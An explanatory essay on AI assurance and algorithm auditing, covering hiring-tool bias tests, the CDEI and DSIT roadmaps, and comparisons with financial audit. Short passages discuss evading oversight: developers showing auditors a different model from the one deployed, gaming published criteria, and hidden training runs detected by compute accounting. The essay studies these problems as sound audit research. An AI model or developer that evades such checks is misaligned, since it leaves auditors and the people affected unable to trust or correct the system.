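The United States is losing one public source of such data. Since 1966, large companies had reported the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination. EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish these and similar reports, and on 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to end the companies' reports, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered employees, not rejected applicants, so they could not show whether a hiring tool was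 biased, but they did help outsiders notice an employer whose workforce looked unusual for its industry.

### Who sets the limits?

Statistics can show that a ratio is 0.70, but not that 0.80 is the right minimum. The UCL group suggests that designers determine the limits by consulting the business and end users and by looking at standards, regulations and common practice. The end users of a hiring tool are recruiters, so rejected applicants, who are harmed by a loose limit, are consulted only if somebody invites them.

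For nearly fifty years, US employers could take the number from the Uniform Guidelines. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, since an employer could be liable for unequal results regardless of its likely intent. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

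The EEOC's agenda projected that the Guidelines' withdrawal would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review noted that this would not affect how other agencies apply them. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring, because disparate-impact liability will not disappear with the Guidelines. Congress wrote this liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind the courts.

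The four-fifths rule may therefore lose its official backing after an auditor has used it to certify a hiring tool, even though the tool and its interview rates have not changed. No other rule is a ready replacement. New York City, for example, requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. If the law doesn't specify the measure and the limit, the developer or employer who pays for the audit can choose both, and the examples above show how easily that choice can decide the result. The auditor should at least insist that both be set before testing begins, and that there be a separate limit on the gap in true positive rates, which a developer cannot close by interviewing more unqualified people.

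## How did "assurance" become the name for all of this?

The tests for explainability, robustness, privacy and bias have little in common. One may need volunteers to read explanations, and another may need the developer to train a model thousands of times. The word "assurance" came to cover them all, but two professions had already been using it, each with a different meaning.

In the mid-1990s, a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants urged accountants to look beyond company accounts and sell "assurance services", which would improve many kinds of information people use to make decisions. Its suggestions included checks on the reliability of computer systems and on the care of elderly people. The IAASB later wrote general rules for such work, including the five elements. Assurance in this sense comes from an outsider who evaluates somebody else's claim.

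Safety engineers use "assurance" for work that the builder does. Before a railway signal or a reactor goes into service, its makers argue in a safety case, or assurance case, that it is safe enough, and a regulator or customer judges the argument. Rushby used the word in this sense for AI software in 1988. Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues (2022) still used it this way when they wrote that AI engineers must "provide assurances that an algorithm will perform as intended".

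An employer who buys a hiring tool could therefore receive two different things called "assurance": the developer's own argument that the tool is accurate and fair, and an independent examiner's conclusion about that argument.

### The third phase of AI ethics

In *AI Assurance Processes* (2020), Kazim and Koshiyama, of the UCL group, divided the history of AI ethics into three phases: principles, processes and, at the time they wrote, assurance. A developer might first publish a principle that its hiring tool will be fair, then adopt a process such as comparing men's and women's interview rates before each release, and finally have to show outsiders that the tool is fair. Kazim and Koshiyama expected the third phase to develop according to how far regulators intervened.

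Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A survey on artificial intelligence assurance*, define assurance much more broadly, as a process "applied at all stages of the AI engineering lifecycle" to ensure that a system's results are valid, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair. They distinguish it from three older terms. Verification checks whether the product of each development stage meets the conditions that applied at the start of that stage. Validation checks whether the system meets its requirements, and testing includes both.

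Batarseh and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers from 1985 onwards and found a "tangled landscape of conflicting approaches". Until the early 1990s, most methods dealt with expert systems, which follow rules drawn from human specialists. Later methods dealt more with machine learning and explanations. The reviewers scored each paper out of ten, but two of the ten points went to papers that declared their own success, so a high score is weak evidence that a method works. They also thought people had rarely used "assurance" for conventional software, which is doubtful, since software companies had employed quality assurance staff for decades.

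The most important word in their definition is "ensuring". By that definition, a developer who removes career breaks from a hiring tool's inputs to make the tool fairer is carrying out assurance. An accountant would say the developer is improving the tool, and that assurance starts when somebody else evaluates it. The definition also doesn't require criteria or a written conclusion.

### The CDEI's programme and the two kinds of audit

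The CDEI launched a programme on AI assurance in 2020 to study how checks are done in fields such as finance, construction, and health and safety, and which methods would suit AI. *The need for effective AI assurance*, a CDEI blog post of 15 April 2021, compared AI to a supermarket ready meal. Shoppers cannot inspect the factory, so they rely on food safety standards, and the manufacturer in turn relies on standards for farms. Employers and applicants likewise need to trust a hiring tool that somebody else built from somebody else's data, but at the time AI had few accepted standards for them to rely on.

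As part of the programme, the UCL team ran four pilots in industry, meant to supply evidence to a debate that had little. The CDEI's roadmap, published that December, acknowledges these pilots and the CDEI's own projects with public bodies in recruitment, policing and defence. It does not report the pilots' findings separately, so readers cannot tell which of its conclusions came from examining real systems and which from interviews and reading.

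The April post also explained that "audit" was causing confusion because people used it for two activities that the CDEI considered "quite different in practice". Business and compliance audits began as checks on financial statements and now also cover areas such as tax and data protection. Bias audits, such as the résumé experiment, come from social science. An employer who asked two suppliers to audit a hiring tool might therefore get a review of the developer's records from one and the results of 1,000 invented applications from the other.

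Two days later, in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the CDEI used this observation to divide assurance methods into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and needs an independent third party. It includes compliance audits, certification and formal verification. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. It includes impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming, relies heavily on judgement, and does not strictly require independence.

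The CDEI warned against using one family where the other is needed. A long impact assessment is a wasteful way for a regulator to check whether developers delete rejected applicants' data on time. But an auditor who works through a checklist will probably miss a harm that nobody thought to include.

The same calculation can belong to different families of assurance. Comparing interview rates is risk assurance when nobody has set a limit, but it becomes compliance assurance once the four-fifths rule applies. The word "assurance" also moved far from its accounting meaning when it stopped requiring independence. If an employer examines its own hiring tool and reports only to its own managers, the work may be useful, but it lacks the three parties that accountants require.

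### What the 2021 roadmap included

On 8 December 2021 the CDEI published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, which presented assurance as the answer to two problems. The information problem is finding out whether a system deserves trust, and the communication problem is getting the evidence to the people who need it in a form they understand. If both are solved, people can have "justified trust", which is trust in a system that deserves it.

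The CDEI took the structure of an assurance engagement from accounting, because it thought accountants had set out the requirements most clearly. It then described nine techniques, on a spectrum from those that suit uncertain and subjective questions to those that suit exact ones. For the hiring tool, they might answer these questions:

| Technique | Question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom might the tool harm once employers use it? |
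| Impact evaluation | Whom has it harmed after a year of use? |
| Risk assessment | Could it bring the company lawsuits or bad publicity? |
| Bias audit | Do men and women get interviews at different rates? |
| Compliance audit | Has the developer followed data protection law and its own rules? |
| Certification | Will an independent body attest that the tool meets a standard? |
| Conformity assessment | Does the tool meet its specification before it goes on sale? |
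| Performance testing | Is it right about at least 88% of applicants? |
| Formal verification | Can a two-point error in a test mark change a given decision? |

At one end of the spectrum, Canada's compulsory impact assessment for government departments asks 48 questions about risk and 33 about ways to reduce it. It can deal with harms that nobody can yet measure, but the answers depend on judgement. Formal verification, at the other end, gives a definite answer, but the CDEI stressed that it cannot guarantee that a system's decisions are fair.

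The middle of the list mixes ways of gathering evidence with ways of using it. A certificate for the hiring tool might rest on a performance test, a bias audit and a review of documents, so certification is not really an alternative to them.

Because AI "auditing" lacked commonly accepted standards, the CDEI considered it closer to advice, which depends heavily on the adviser's judgement. It wanted standards bodies to start with how organisations should manage AI and how to measure properties such as bias. Agreeing on how much bias is acceptable would be harder, and the CDEI doubted that one limit could suit every use. It also warned that a certificate not based on an agreed standard could create false confidence.

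The word also suited the government's economic aims. The CDEI noted that the UK's cyber security industry employed 43,000 people in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. It hoped AI assurance would grow in the same way, since the UK was already strong in legal and professional services.

### Did the term come from UCL?

ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) gives a tidy account of the term's origin. It reports on a panel at the institute's first conference on AI assurance, where Kazim was one of four speakers. According to ICAEW, he and his UCL colleagues set out to audit algorithms as seriously as accountants audit finances. They developed the ideas of explainability, robustness, privacy and bias "before coming to assurance as an umbrella term", and their work contributed to the CDEI's roadmap.

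Documents from the time support the last part. The CDEI described its work with the UCL team in April 2021, and the roadmap credits the pilots. The roadmap also uses Kazim and Koshiyama's company, Holistic AI, as its example of risk assessment and lists the same four properties.

The rest may be true of the group's own thinking, but it does not show that the wider use of the term came from UCL. Rushby had written about assurance for AI software more than thirty years earlier, and the CDEI traced the idea to accounting. The CDEI's programme and Kazim and Koshiyama's paper are both from 2020, so the dates alone do not show which influenced the other. The CDEI and the UCL group may have influenced each other, since *Towards algorithm auditing* lists the CDEI among its authors' affiliations.

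The UCL group also used the word more narrowly, for only the last of the four activities in its framework. In 2022 Koshiyama and colleagues predicted a new industry of "auditing and assurance of algorithms", a phrase that pairs the two activities rather than making one a form of the other. Most likely, the CDEI borrowed the term and its structure from accountants, and the UCL group supplied the four audit targets and some practical experience. The neater account of the term's origin appeals both to a company that sells assurance and to an institute whose members might provide it.

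Kazim and Koshiyama were not convinced by the comparison with accounting. In *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022), they and four colleagues from Holistic AI adopted the definition by Batarseh and colleagues instead of the accountants' one. They argued that AI assurance covers a broader field than accounting or cyber security, and that technology may develop faster than its standards.

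### One word, many definitions

A common name helps people who have a question but don't know which method answers it. An employer worried about hidden discrimination and an employer who needs to prove compliance can both start by looking for assurance, and a good supplier will offer them different work. But the name is also broad enough that a supplier can sell almost anything under it. DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a review of the market by a forum of UK regulators, found services ranging from "light-touch advisory support" to a check of a system over its whole life.

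The definitions disagree on basic points, such as whether assurance includes managing or fixing the problems that it finds:

| Source | What assurance is | Includes managing or fixing problems? | Requires an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAASB | An evaluation against criteria that ends in a written conclusion | No | Yes |
| Koshiyama and colleagues | A declaration that a system conforms to standards, practices or regulations | No, a separate step | Left open |
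| Batarseh and colleagues | A process that makes a system's results valid, fair and trustworthy | Yes | No |
| MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025) | A process for finding, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life | Yes | No |
| DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) | Ways to measure, evaluate and communicate whether a system is trustworthy | No | No |

MITRE is a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, and DSIT is the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under MITRE's definition, a developer who keeps finding and reducing risks in its hiring tool is providing assurance even if no outsider sees the results. DSIT's definition also allows the developer to assess itself, but requires it to communicate what it finds.

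*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) separates assurance from auditing. Its researchers chose "assurance" because they wanted evaluations to be proactive, constructive and possibly voluntary, and they thought "auditing" sounded retrospective and punitive. In accounting, however, an audit is the most familiar form of assurance. The distinction also doesn't fit the internal audits described by Raji and colleagues, which take place before launch and are meant to improve the product.

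The speakers at the 2025 conference did not agree on what assurance meant. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, who co-wrote *Towards algorithm auditing*, said there was no fixed definition. He started from the idea of an evidence-based evaluation against declared objectives and requirements, which is close to the accountants' definition. Mark Cankett, a partner at Deloitte, connected the word with comfort and saw assurance as a flexible tool for many concerns. Kazim compared it to a doctor diagnosing a patient, treating them and then declaring them well, which again combines examination with treatment.

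Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) said that his organisation usually uses the term "conformity assessment" instead. He divided this into testing, which covers products, and certification, which covers organisations. BSI already certifies organisations against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These terms are narrower, but they make it easier to see what somebody has checked. A developer with an ISO 42001 certificate has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but its hiring tool could still fail the four-fifths rule. If the developer advertises only that it has "AI assurance", an employer may not realise that the certificate covers the developer's management of AI and not the tool itself.

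In *AI assurance?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found no common vocabulary for methods of assessing AI risks. Some organisations used "algorithm audit" for work that others called a risk or impact assessment.

Critics also object to what assurers choose to examine. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue that most methods assess harm to individuals from a finished system and leave out harm to communities and the environment during development, such as pollution from mining, low-paid work labelling data, and the energy used in training. A hiring tool could do well on all four UCL targets even if its developer relied on exploited workers to label the résumés.

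One objection is that many of these harms are not specific to AI, since laptops need mined metals too. Thomas and colleagues reply that AI assurers should adapt the supply-chain checks other industries already use. The problem lies more in current practice than in the accountants' definition, which would let a practitioner examine a developer's labour conditions or energy use if suitable criteria existed. But a company that chooses what to have examined has little reason to include either.

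### From a market to a profession

After the roadmap, the CDEI concentrated on persuading companies to use assurance. Its December 2022 post, *From roadmap to reality*, announced a report on what helped or hindered its use in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. The CDEI later launched a portfolio of assurance techniques, which Computer Weekly reported alongside a think tank's warning about "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to excuse harm. The government's 2023 white paper on regulating AI then gave assurance an official role. According to the government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, it would help organisations put the white paper's five regulatory principles into practice. The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, within the government.

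The vocabulary remained a problem. For a report that DSIT published in November 2024, the consultancy DG Cities investigated what different industries call the evaluation of AI. Ed Houghton, who led the research, described this work in a guest blog post.

By September 2025, when DSIT published its roadmap for third-party assurance, the government was more worried about the quality of assurance than about whether companies would buy it. DSIT estimated that the UK market was worth just over £1 billion in 2024, but acknowledged that the quality of the assurance being sold was unclear. People could get certificates of competence in AI assurance, but not from any organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. DSIT also cited a report that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could themselves cause harm.

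DSIT considered three ways to raise quality. With hiring tools, for example, it could certify or register the individual auditor, certify the auditor's method of testing for bias, or accredit the auditor's firm. Its plan left out certification of the AI products themselves.

DSIT chose to begin with individual assurers, because certifying methods or accrediting firms would require technical standards, which were still few and new. Certifying a method might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not, and would make the method harder to update. Certification could also be slow. Under one international scheme, certifying cyber security products took six months to a year on average. DSIT thought it was too early for a regulated professional body as well, so it planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that assurers need. Audit might be the first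 specialism to get professional certification, because it was relatively mature.

The plan also covered access to information. Assurers told DSIT that clients often withheld what they needed, because of commercial secrecy or because nobody had kept proper records. DSIT wanted a map of what each kind of service requires, from documents alone to full white-box access. The UCL group's seven levels deal with much the same question. DSIT also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, to open for applications in spring 2026.

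In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, Esther Mallowah, the accountancy institute's head of technology policy, welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which match principles in the institute's own code. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) had also set out options for turning AI assurance into a profession.

The consortium that was to do this work started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) reported the launch on 9 June. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the group that advises the consortium on behalf of companies, and BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* (BCS) lists BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada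 Lovelace Institute among the other founding members and gives the initial term as one year. The list of founding members does not include an accountants' institute, although accounting supplied the original model.

The announcement's forecasts for this market are also rough. BCS repeated the government's estimate that the market could grow from £1.01 billion to £18.8 billion by 2035, almost nineteenfold, while a techUK director expected it to grow sixfold over the next decade.

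In September 2026, the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs were still under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make results from different assurers comparable. The innovation fund was behind its original timetable, and techUK was still planning to discuss the fund's priorities "as it opens for applications". There was no agreed list of skills and no professional body to uphold standards. An employer hiring an auditor for its screening tool therefore still had no register to consult and had to judge the auditor's competence itself.

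## Where does the comparison with financial audit hold, and where does it fail?

An algorithm auditor can copy most of what a financial auditor does: agree the scope, gather evidence, test it and write an opinion. Financial auditors also have settled rules, a single unit of measurement and regulators who inspect their work, which algorithm auditors lack. Laws and funding could supply some of this, but no law can give a privacy leak and an unfair interview rate a common unit of measurement.

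### Criteria

Financial auditors check accounts against published rules, and governments need not write those rules. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) points out that in Japan a private body, the Accounting Standards Board of Japan, develops and publishes them.

Algorithm auditors have many competing criteria instead. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems rather than separate components, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents gave the auditor no explicit role, and about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The reviewers concluded that these audits resembled ordinary evaluations more than formal audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) found that the few existing frameworks differ in scope, measures and method.

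Even a single audit target, such as bias, can involve dozens of criteria. According to Tech Policy Press' *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits Are Coming*, the US standards institute NIST has identified over 50 types of bias, and correcting one may create another. Practitioners lack a common list of criteria and want one. In interviews for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), one auditor wanted guidance on the parts of an audit that don't concern fairness, and another, who was piecing together several standards, wanted a single resource on explainability, privacy and transparency.

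This gap can be narrowed without everyone agreeing on the best criteria. Accounting rules let a company value its inventory in more than one way, provided it discloses which method it used. A standard for hiring tools could likewise let developers choose between two definitions of fairness and require them to publish their choice. But the choice matters more in hiring, because it affects who gets an interview and not just a figure in the accounts.

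### Subject matter

A company's auditor receives a finished set of accounts for a particular year, whereas an algorithm's auditor first has to agree with the client what to examine. Besides the options ICAEW listed, such as the training data, Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* mentions the problem the system is meant to solve and the organisation that manages the system.

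*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose first author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, suggests the system card as the equivalent of a company's accounts. In a system card, a developer describes its system's properties and risks. The developer's safety and security measures would correspond to the company's internal controls. The developer of the hiring tool might publish the tool's interview rates by group, worst-case accuracy and privacy guarantee, and the auditor would check them.

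The analogy is good but incomplete, because accounting rules prescribe what accounts contain, while developers mostly decide what goes into a system card. If a developer claims only that it thought about safety before release, an auditor can confirm the claim, but readers will learn almost nothing. Lawmakers or standards bodies could fix this by prescribing what system cards contain. For a hiring tool, a page of required figures would be a reasonable start.

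A harder difference to remove is that financial audits cover a year that has ended, and auditors explicitly give no assurance about the company's future. An employer who reads an audit of a hiring tool wants assurance about how it will treat next year's applicants. Monitoring the tool after the audit helps by providing newer evidence, but it can't guarantee how the tool will behave in the future.

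### Materiality without a common unit

Everything in a set of accounts is expressed in money, so auditors can add errors together. Suppose a company with a materiality threshold of £500,000 has overstated its sales by £300,000, overvalued its stock by £150,000 and left out a bill for £100,000. Each error is below the threshold, but together they inflate profit by £550,000, so the accounts are materially wrong.

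Suppose the hiring tool narrowly meets four limits. Its ratio of interview rates is 0.82 against a minimum of 0.80, and its worst-case accuracy is 89% against a minimum of 88%. An attack on its privacy shows that ε is at least 0.9, just below the 1 that the developer claims. Its explanations name the same main inputs in 18 out of 20 runs, against a minimum of 17. An auditor can't add up these four near-failures to decide whether together they are a material failure, because they have no common unit.

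An auditor could score each result out of 100 and take the average, but then good privacy could compensate for discrimination. If the auditor instead converts the results into money by counting expected fines and compensation, harm that nobody discovers adds nothing to the total. Counting the people harmed seems fairer, but a privacy leak mainly affects former employees, while bias affects applicants, and a leaked phone number is less serious than a lost job.

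The practical solution is for the auditor to set a separate limit and give a separate opinion for each target, but this raises the chance that at least one opinion is wrong. If each opinion has a 5% chance of missing a material fault, and the misses are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the four opinions is wrong (1 − 0.95⁴). To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor would have to cut the risk for each target to about 1.3%, which requires much more testing.

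Auditors also have no agreed threshold for how much a system must change before it needs a new certificate, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes. This part of the gap will probably shrink with practice, since accountants' usual starting point for materiality, 5% of profit, is itself only a working convention.

### Evidence

Algorithm auditors have better evidence than financial auditors in one respect, because they can repeat a test and change one input. The auditor of a hiring tool, for example, can submit 1,000 invented résumés, then change one detail and submit them again to see whether the results differ. A financial auditor cannot make a company's customers repeat last year's purchases to check that the sales were real.

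A financial auditor can check a company's stated balance against the bank's record. An algorithm auditor usually has no outside record of how many models a developer trained or which one its customers use, so the developer could show the auditor a fairer version of a hiring tool than the one it sells.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes some substitutes. Auditors could develop statistical signatures for a model and use them to check that the deployed version is the one they examined. They could also compare a developer's declared use of computing power with its logs, a method the paper calls compute accounting. A large hidden training run would then appear as unexplained use, much as a hidden payment appears when an accountant compares the ledger with the bank statement. Compute accounting is technically hard to do well, and it would not help with a hiring tool small enough to train on a laptop.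 For such a tool, the employers' own logs may be the closest equivalent to a letter from the bank.

The paper also proposes that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This works in finance partly because large companies generally need an audit by law. A developer with no such duty can end the engagement and look for another auditor.

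### Independence, Enron and Wirecard

Financial audit has itself had serious failures of independence. When the US energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting ($27 million) as for auditing ($25 million). According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the consulting meant that Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped design, and the firm's internal incentives favoured keeping the client happy.

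Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditors' independence, made executives more accountable and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The reforms reduced some of the conflicts of interest that arise when auditors also advise the companies they audit, but companies still pay their auditors. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised audits for inattention to detail and for box-checking that could miss systemic problems.

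Reform in one country did not prevent a similar scandal in another. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of the cash it had reported probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Germany then raised auditors' liability and tightened its rules on how often companies must change auditors.

Financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, even with rules that algorithm auditors lack, and this weakens the comparison. Many people believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. An applicant who reads that a hiring tool has passed an audit may make the same mistake.

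Algorithm auditors start from a weaker position than financial auditors. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, warn that little stops an auditor from making audits easy to pass to win customers. Developers can then shop for a favourable opinion, and an auditor who adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. Auditors of the most advanced models also depend on developers for access, so one who displeases a developer may lose the chance to examine its next model, whereas an accountant who displeases a client loses a fee.

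Regulators could close much of this gap by copying existing rules. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when a single client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the limit may have to be higher for the most advanced AI because so few companies develop it. The ordinary limit seems workable for hiring tools because they have many vendors.

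A bolder change would stop the developer from choosing the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose instead, or paying auditors from a central fund. Insurers could also pay. Evidence on how well such arrangements work is limited, though, and finance has mostly kept the system in which the client pays.

Distance from the client can also make an audit worse. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* describes an early audit of Anthropic's models by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC tried to stay impartial by telling the company little about its approach. After seeing the results, Anthropic concluded that sharing more information beforehand would have helped ARC find worrying behaviour.

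### Liability and oversight of auditors

In finance, regulators can punish a bad auditor and investors can sue one. Few places have anything similar for algorithm auditors. One exception is Malta, where a statute makes the country's digital innovation authority responsible for the integrity and quality of technology audits, according to *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

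*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" on the model of the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who broke the rules. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI companies and auditing firms, to stop the industry from controlling it. Legislators could create such a body, but it would still need qualified people and useful standards to enforce.

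Liability is harder to copy from financial audit. An auditor usually has far less money than the developer whose system it examines. If it could be sued for all the harm a widely used system causes, it might sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which need auditing most. The paper therefore suggests limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, drawn so that neither the auditor nor the developer escapes responsibility for the same harm. An auditor's failure is also harder to prove. A shareholder can see the share price fall when false accounts come to light, but an applicant who received one rejection can seldom tell that an auditor missed something.

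### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues' "criterion audit" is the fullest attempt to transfer the financial model to algorithms. They define it as an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or other normative framework. All of them worked for BABL AI, which has used the method for audits under New York City's hiring law since 2022, so they have both practical experience and a commercial interest in audits.

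They set four conditions:

- The auditor uses standardised criteria that anyone can read.
- The audit measures compliance with a specific framework, such as a regulation.
- The auditor has standardised training and accreditation, and follows professional rules on quality and ethics.
- The public can see at least part of the results.

As with ForHumanity's yes-or-no rules, the evidence on each criterion has to lead to a clear answer.

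The procedure has five steps. For the hiring tool, the auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how it works and what testing the developer has done. The developer then submits documents to show that each criterion is met, and the auditor forms a provisional opinion. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by watching the developer recalculate the interview rates. The auditor then publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. Finally, the tool receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

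Lam and colleagues have the developer run the tests and the auditor verify them. They also allow auditors to test the system directly, but think that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge how rigorous the tests were. That argument is not entirely convincing, since financial auditors routinely do their own testing and a developer can choose test data that make its tool look good. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Using both methods would make the audit slower but harder for the developer to manipulate.

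They applied the framework to the New York law, which explicitly requires only a calculation of the tool's effect on different groups. They wrote 14 criteria: eight on the calculation, three on governance and three on risk assessment. For example, the developer has to justify what it counts as a favourable outcome and name a party responsible for bias who can influence changes to the product.

The extra criteria can change how the auditor interprets the calculation. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool recommends 50 of each, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1.0. The developer's risk assessment, however, shows that recruiters contact only the 20 people on the first page of results. If that page lists 15 men and 5 women, recruiters contact 15% of the men and 5% of the women, and the ratio is 0.33. An auditor who looked only at the recommendations would certify the 1.0 and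 miss this disparity.

Lam and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. An audit against a law with weak requirements is itself weak. Overly narrow criteria turn the audit into a checklist, and a company could study the published criteria to game them. Auditors get little formal training and mostly learn to make difficult judgements on the job. The method also needs regulators, accreditation bodies and standard-setters that did not yet exist in a developed form.

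The comparison also fails because algorithm auditors have no widely accepted definitions for their opinions. A reader of company accounts can look up exactly what a qualified opinion or a disclaimer means, but two algorithm auditors may mean different things by "pass". The New York law does not even require a tool to pass. Lam and colleagues have shown that the accountants' procedure transfers quite well, but its value still depends on legislators choosing criteria that address the harm.

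### Can written standards keep up?

One objection to the whole project is that AI changes faster than anyone can write standards for auditing it. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) called creating such standards "actively harmful", mainly because it produces many inconsistent standards that people ignore. The milder journal version (Manheim and colleagues, 2025) warns that current approaches "can be" harmful.

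They give several reasons why a fixed standard goes out of date. The product changes. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained new underlying models and the ability to read and create images. Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted. People also find new uses for existing models. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans. Internal audits of the model had not tested for this because people assumed a system that only produced text could not do it. A good score on a fixed test also means less once its questions become known.

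Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would develop methods and standards, revise them and declare old ones obsolete. Developers, regulators and people harmed by AI would all take part. The board would have auditors examine how a company develops AI and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as the finished product. Financial accounting also has permanent bodies that revise written rules, and Manheim and colleagues use them as an example, so the proposal is less radical than their objection to standards suggests. They object mainly to standards that nobody has the authority to maintain.

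Manheim and colleagues also take from finance a strict view of what an auditor should report. If a developer corrected a gap between men's and women's interview rates as soon as the auditor found it, they would still have the auditor report the original gap, because the developer had built and submitted an unsafe system and might have let other faults through. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let companies fix problems before the results are published. That gives companies more reason to cooperate, but it could leave readers unaware that the developer's own checks had failed. An auditor could encourage cooperation and still inform readers by reporting the fault and the correction together.

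*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) proposes that outside groups carry out informal audits alongside the official ones, because companies look for loopholes in rigid standards. Informal audits can adapt quickly to a new product, but they lack the consistency that makes two sets of financial accounts comparable.

How serious the problem is depends on what the auditor measures. A test for dangerous abilities in a new language model may be useless within a year. A comparison of interview rates can stay useful through many generations of technology, because it measures what happens to applicants rather than how the tool works. The lack of standards still affects policy. *Required Evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists it among the arguments against compulsory evaluations, along with the cost to small businesses.

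### Knowledge, comfort and accountability

Critics also doubt that audits do much good even when auditors follow the rules. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) examined whether audits can make companies and public agencies answer for harm. Their main warning, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, is that a badly designed audit is meaningless at best, and at worst distracts from the harm or even excuses it. For example, a vendor might advertise its hiring tool as "independently audited for bias" when the auditor compared men with women and never looked at older applicants.

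*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a think tank report by Goodman and Trehu, still describes audits as a useful, flexible form of regulation that governments and private organisations can share. The remedy for audit-washing is then to define "audit" clearly and set adequate standards. If the criteria were published, readers could at least see when an audit had not tested for age bias.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a deeper criticism of auditing in general, arguing that it produces comfort more than knowledge. He also described a "regress of mistrust", in which people who distrust a company turn to its auditor, then begin to distrust the auditor and ask for the auditor to be audited. The creation of the PCAOB fits this pattern.

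Lam and colleagues accept that a criterion audit is meant to provide comfort, but they want public criteria and results so that outsiders can judge whether the comfort is justified. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a pass is informative only if it is hard enough for biased tools to get. Suppose half of all hiring tools are seriously biased, and an auditor passes 95% of the sound tools and 90% of the biased ones. A pass then raises the chance that a tool is sound from 50% to only 51%. If the auditor passed 20% of the biased tools instead, a pass would raise it to 83%. An employer might feel equally reassured in both cases.

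Nobody has published such rates for algorithm auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would be a clear warning that the audits are unreliable, though agreement would not prove that both auditors were right. This seems a better answer to Power than adding another layer of supervision, because it would test whether the existing layer works.

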